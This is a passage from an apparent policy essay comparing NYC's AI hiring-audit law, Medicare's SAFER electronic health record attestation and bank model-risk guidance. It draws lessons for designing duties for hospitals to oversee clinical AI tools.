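Some employers probably withhold their audits deliberately. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad result could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and an employer's lawyers may consider that a bigger risk than a city fine of up to $1,500 a day.

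The published audits are also hard to find and incomplete. Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them, and many lacked demographic data for some applicants. If another 50 women in the example above had not stated their sex, and the software had rejected them all, the women's impact ratio would be 0.53 rather than the reported 0.8. Employers may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless statistics, but the results it hides are mostly those of Indigenous applicants. Hospitals that check a model for bias with ten minority patients also have too few people for meaningful statistics.

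### Who checked the employers?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. The state comptroller examined the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

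The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 were already known to have published an audit. The department therefore checked the paperwork only of employers that had published, which gives employers that are undecided about publishing another reason not to.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted most of the recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to do this, but the state's auditors concluded that the department had the power and rarely used it.

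Gerchick and colleagues found posted audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. Lack of money is unlikely to explain why so few posted audits, since companies of that size can afford an auditor, but they may have trouble getting information from their suppliers. The law binds employers, most of which rent their software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the model or its training data.

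The city is now running a rough experiment in enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a division for research and data analysis, and a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. If the same employers post many more audits in 2027, weak enforcement will look like the main reason they posted so few before, because they are unlikely to have become much more capable in a year.

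The law affected some employers before anyone enforced it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided AI hiring tools altogether. One employer in the Cornell study used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Applicants gain from this only if the people who now read their applications are less biased than the software, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

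### A safety review that hospitals must say they have done

The SAFER guides, which ONC commissioned in 2012, are checklists for the safe use of electronic health records. They cover, for example, what to do when the system fails, how to test it after an upgrade and how to monitor alerts. Many of the failures at the Brigham and in the VA's record rollout are of the kind the guides are meant to prevent. A hospital assembles a team and rates how far it follows each recommendation.

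The SAFER guides were voluntary until 2022, when Medicare began requiring hospitals to attest every year that they had reviewed them. In *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*, Sittig, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) describe how they then cut the guides from 147 recommendations to 88, partly because every hospital now had to read them, and added advice on using AI in clinical care. They also replaced the ratings "not", "partially" and "fully" implemented with a five-point scale. Hospitals had complained that a practice in place across 95% of the organisation still counted as partial, which left them with too many partial ratings to set priorities. The complaint suggests that these hospitals were using the guides to decide what to improve, not only to meet the requirement.

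For 2026, hospitals must use the new edition and must answer "yes", according to the Quality Reporting Center (2026). The review earns no points in Medicare's scoring, but answering "no" means failing a required attestation. An ordinary hospital that fails one loses three-quarters of that year's increase in its Medicare inpatient rates, according to CMS's manual (2026). If the increase were 3%, a hospital with $40 million of such payments would lose about $900,000. A critical access hospital would receive 100% of its reasonable costs instead of 101%, so one with $10 million of Medicare costs would lose about $100,000.

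This is a severe penalty for failing to do something rather easy. Hospitals only have to attest that they have reviewed the recommendations, not that they follow them. A hospital that rated itself at zero on all 88 could truthfully answer "yes", as could one that followed them all, so CMS can't use the answers to decide which hospitals need help.

Little published evidence shows how far hospitals follow the guides, and Sittig and colleagues give no figures. Some studies, such as *Bridging Global Frameworks and Local Practice* in Kuwait, rely on hospitals' own ratings. The Leapfrog Group's test, which uses made-up patients, would be a better measure because it tests the software directly. If scores rose faster after 2022 than before, the requirement might be part of the reason, but the ten-year analysis of those scores stopped in 2018.

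CMS could learn more by collecting the ratings, but hospitals might then rate themselves too highly. One item on the form would still be useful to collect, a box that hospitals can tick if their record software lacks a feature they need to follow a recommendation. Each hospital currently records this for its own use. If hundreds of one supplier's customers ticked the same box, regulators would have good evidence that the supplier was at fault.

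### How banks check their models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on managing the risks of these models. It is widely known by the Federal Reserve's label, SR 11-7. In April 2026 they replaced it with a looser version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of the same practices:

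- The bank keeps an inventory of its models.
- It normally validates a model before first use, and limits or watches the model more closely if it can't wait.
- It compares the model's predictions with what happened, and decides in advance how to respond to poor results.
- Experts who are independent of the developers challenge the model. They need enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

Hospitals need a very similar sequence of oversight. The guidance also covers models that banks buy. It acknowledges that a supplier may not reveal its code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to check whether the model's predictions come true. A hospital could check a sepsis score in the same way without seeing Epic's formula.

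One likely reason this work became routine is that bank examiners visit regularly and can ask to see the inventory and the latest validation, so a bank cannot avoid scrutiny by posting nothing on its website. Banks also have a strong incentive of their own, because a bank that uses a bad credit model to make loans loses its own money, and the missed payments appear in its accounts. By contrast, when a sepsis alert misses a patient, the patient suffers most of the harm.

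The 2026 guidance may help show which reason matters more. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. If large banks keep validating their models as thoroughly as before, self-interest or habit must explain much of this work, but if they cut their validation teams, the examiners probably mattered a good deal.

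The guidance is less useful as evidence about organisations with few staff, because supervisors have largely excused small banks. The new version is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also cites a 2025 notice in which the OCC explained that the old guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. Presumably some small banks, or their examiners, had thought it did. Neither supervisor reports how much the work cost small banks.

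Both documents exclude generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems, and the supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind it. The Brigham's thyroid alert, which failed for more than three years, would therefore not have counted as a model.

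### When a duty changes practice

| | New York's hiring law | SAFER attestation | Bank guidance, 2011 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone inspect? | Rarely, and mostly after complaints | CMS receives a "yes" | Yes, examiners do |
| Can an inspector see a failure? | Seldom, because employers judge whether the law applies | Only a failure to do the review | Yes, from the bank's own records |
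| Must the supplier help? | No | No | No, but the bank can test the results |
| Can the deployer pay? | Large employers can | Most can afford the review, but perhaps not the repairs | Large banks can, and small ones are mostly excused |

Legal duties can fail even when organisations have the money to comply. Many of the New York employers were large and rich, but they could stay silent without anyone being able to prove a breach. A large penalty can also fail if it applies to the wrong thing. Under the SAFER requirement, CMS can penalise a hospital for skipping the review, but the attestation gives it no grounds to penalise one that reviews its alerts, finds that nobody monitors them and does nothing.

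None of the three duties shows what happens when an inspector can see the result and the deployer is short of staff. The English programme for AI in chest diagnostics comes closer. Most of its imaging networks struggled to supply the data their funding depended on, but they kept trying. This suggests that a duty can get such organisations to do some measurement, provided that funding depends on the measurement itself and not on a statement that somebody has thought about it.

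Suppliers remain a weak point in all these arrangements. In August 2026 CMS decided that hospitals' record software would no longer need certified functions for calculating some of the measures that hospitals report. According to the Healthcare Financial Management Association (2026), some commenters asked CMS to monitor how suppliers changed these functions. CMS replied that hospitals are ultimately responsible for the accuracy of what they submit and so should work closely with their suppliers, but that advice is little help to a rural hospital with no bargaining power.

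### Five ways to design a duty

A government could impose the same duty on every deployer. This is simple to explain and gives every patient the same protection on paper, but a demanding duty could keep useful tools out of poor hospitals. Some employers in New York gave up a tool rather than deal with a rule about it. Whether that does harm depends on the tool. A hospital that gave up Epic's first sepsis model would have lost very little, but one with no radiologist at night might lose a lot by giving up a good tool for reading X-rays. A small hospital also could not meet some demands however much it spent, such as proving each quarter that its sepsis score still catches as many cases.

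Scaling the duty to the size of the organisation avoids requiring small organisations to do what they can't. American regulators have taken this approach to banks and to discrimination in clinical tools. The argument for it is stronger for banks, because a small bank's failure does less damage to the financial system than a large one's, and deposit insurance protects most of its customers. A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed in a 25-bed hospital is in just as much danger as one in a teaching hospital. Lighter duties would leave patients in small hospitals less protected, often where nobody is likely to detect the fault by other means.

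Size is also a poor guide to what a hospital can do. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals can call on the analysts of a large system, yet a rule based on the number of beds would exempt them. Exempting only hospitals without access to analysts would avoid this, but it would give independent hospitals a reason to stay without them, so the rule would have to come with some help or a deadline. CMS has used deadlines for other technical requirements. When small and rural hospitals asked for leeway over exchanging records, CMS delayed the change by a year and pointed to hardship exceptions, which last no more than five years.

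The law could place the duty to monitor on providers, which can pool the data and repair the model. New York City could not easily do this, because it has power over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would let applicants sue developers and sellers of hiring tools as well as employers. But a provider can't see everything that goes wrong at a customer's site, and hospitals with the same supplier got very different scores in the Leapfrog tests. The threat of lawsuits could also make providers less willing to look for faults, as it seems to have made employers less willing to publish their audits.

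Shared services would address the shortage of analysts more directly. At Stanford's rate of 115 hours for two models, a hospital with five models would need about 290 hours of auditing a year, or roughly 15% of one full-time job. Few data scientists will move to a small town for such a small part-time job. Fifty such hospitals could together employ seven or eight full-time, and the team would need less time per audit where the hospitals used the same products. But like other outside helpers, a shared team can't make a hospital act on its reports, and managers may come to think of AI oversight as the team's job.

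The strictest option is to bar an organisation from using a tool until it proves it can oversee the tool. This would prevent the common situation in which a hospital starts using a tool before deciding who is responsible for it. But a ban would be hardest on poor hospitals, and it might not even keep AI out of them. Doctors without an approved tool can use a chatbot on their phones, which the hospital can't measure. A ban would also exclude organisations that could have learned to oversee a tool while using it, as the hospital in Hebei did. It could also reward good paperwork, because a hospital can produce a policy and a list of committee members much faster than a working programme.

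Much depends on what counts as proof. A regulator could ask every hospital for a few things that are cheap to do and easy to inspect:

- a list of the tools in use
- a daily count of each tool's alerts
- the results of a test with made-up patients
- the name of someone who can switch each tool off, with the date they last did so in a drill

A 25-bed hospital could manage these checks without a data scientist, and an inspector could review them in a morning. Providers and shared teams could then do the statistical work that needs thousands of patients. No country seems to have tried this combination. A small hospital could still pass every check while its sepsis score slowly became less accurate. Its patients would depend on a supplier or an outside team to notice the decline, and on someone at the hospital to act on the warning.
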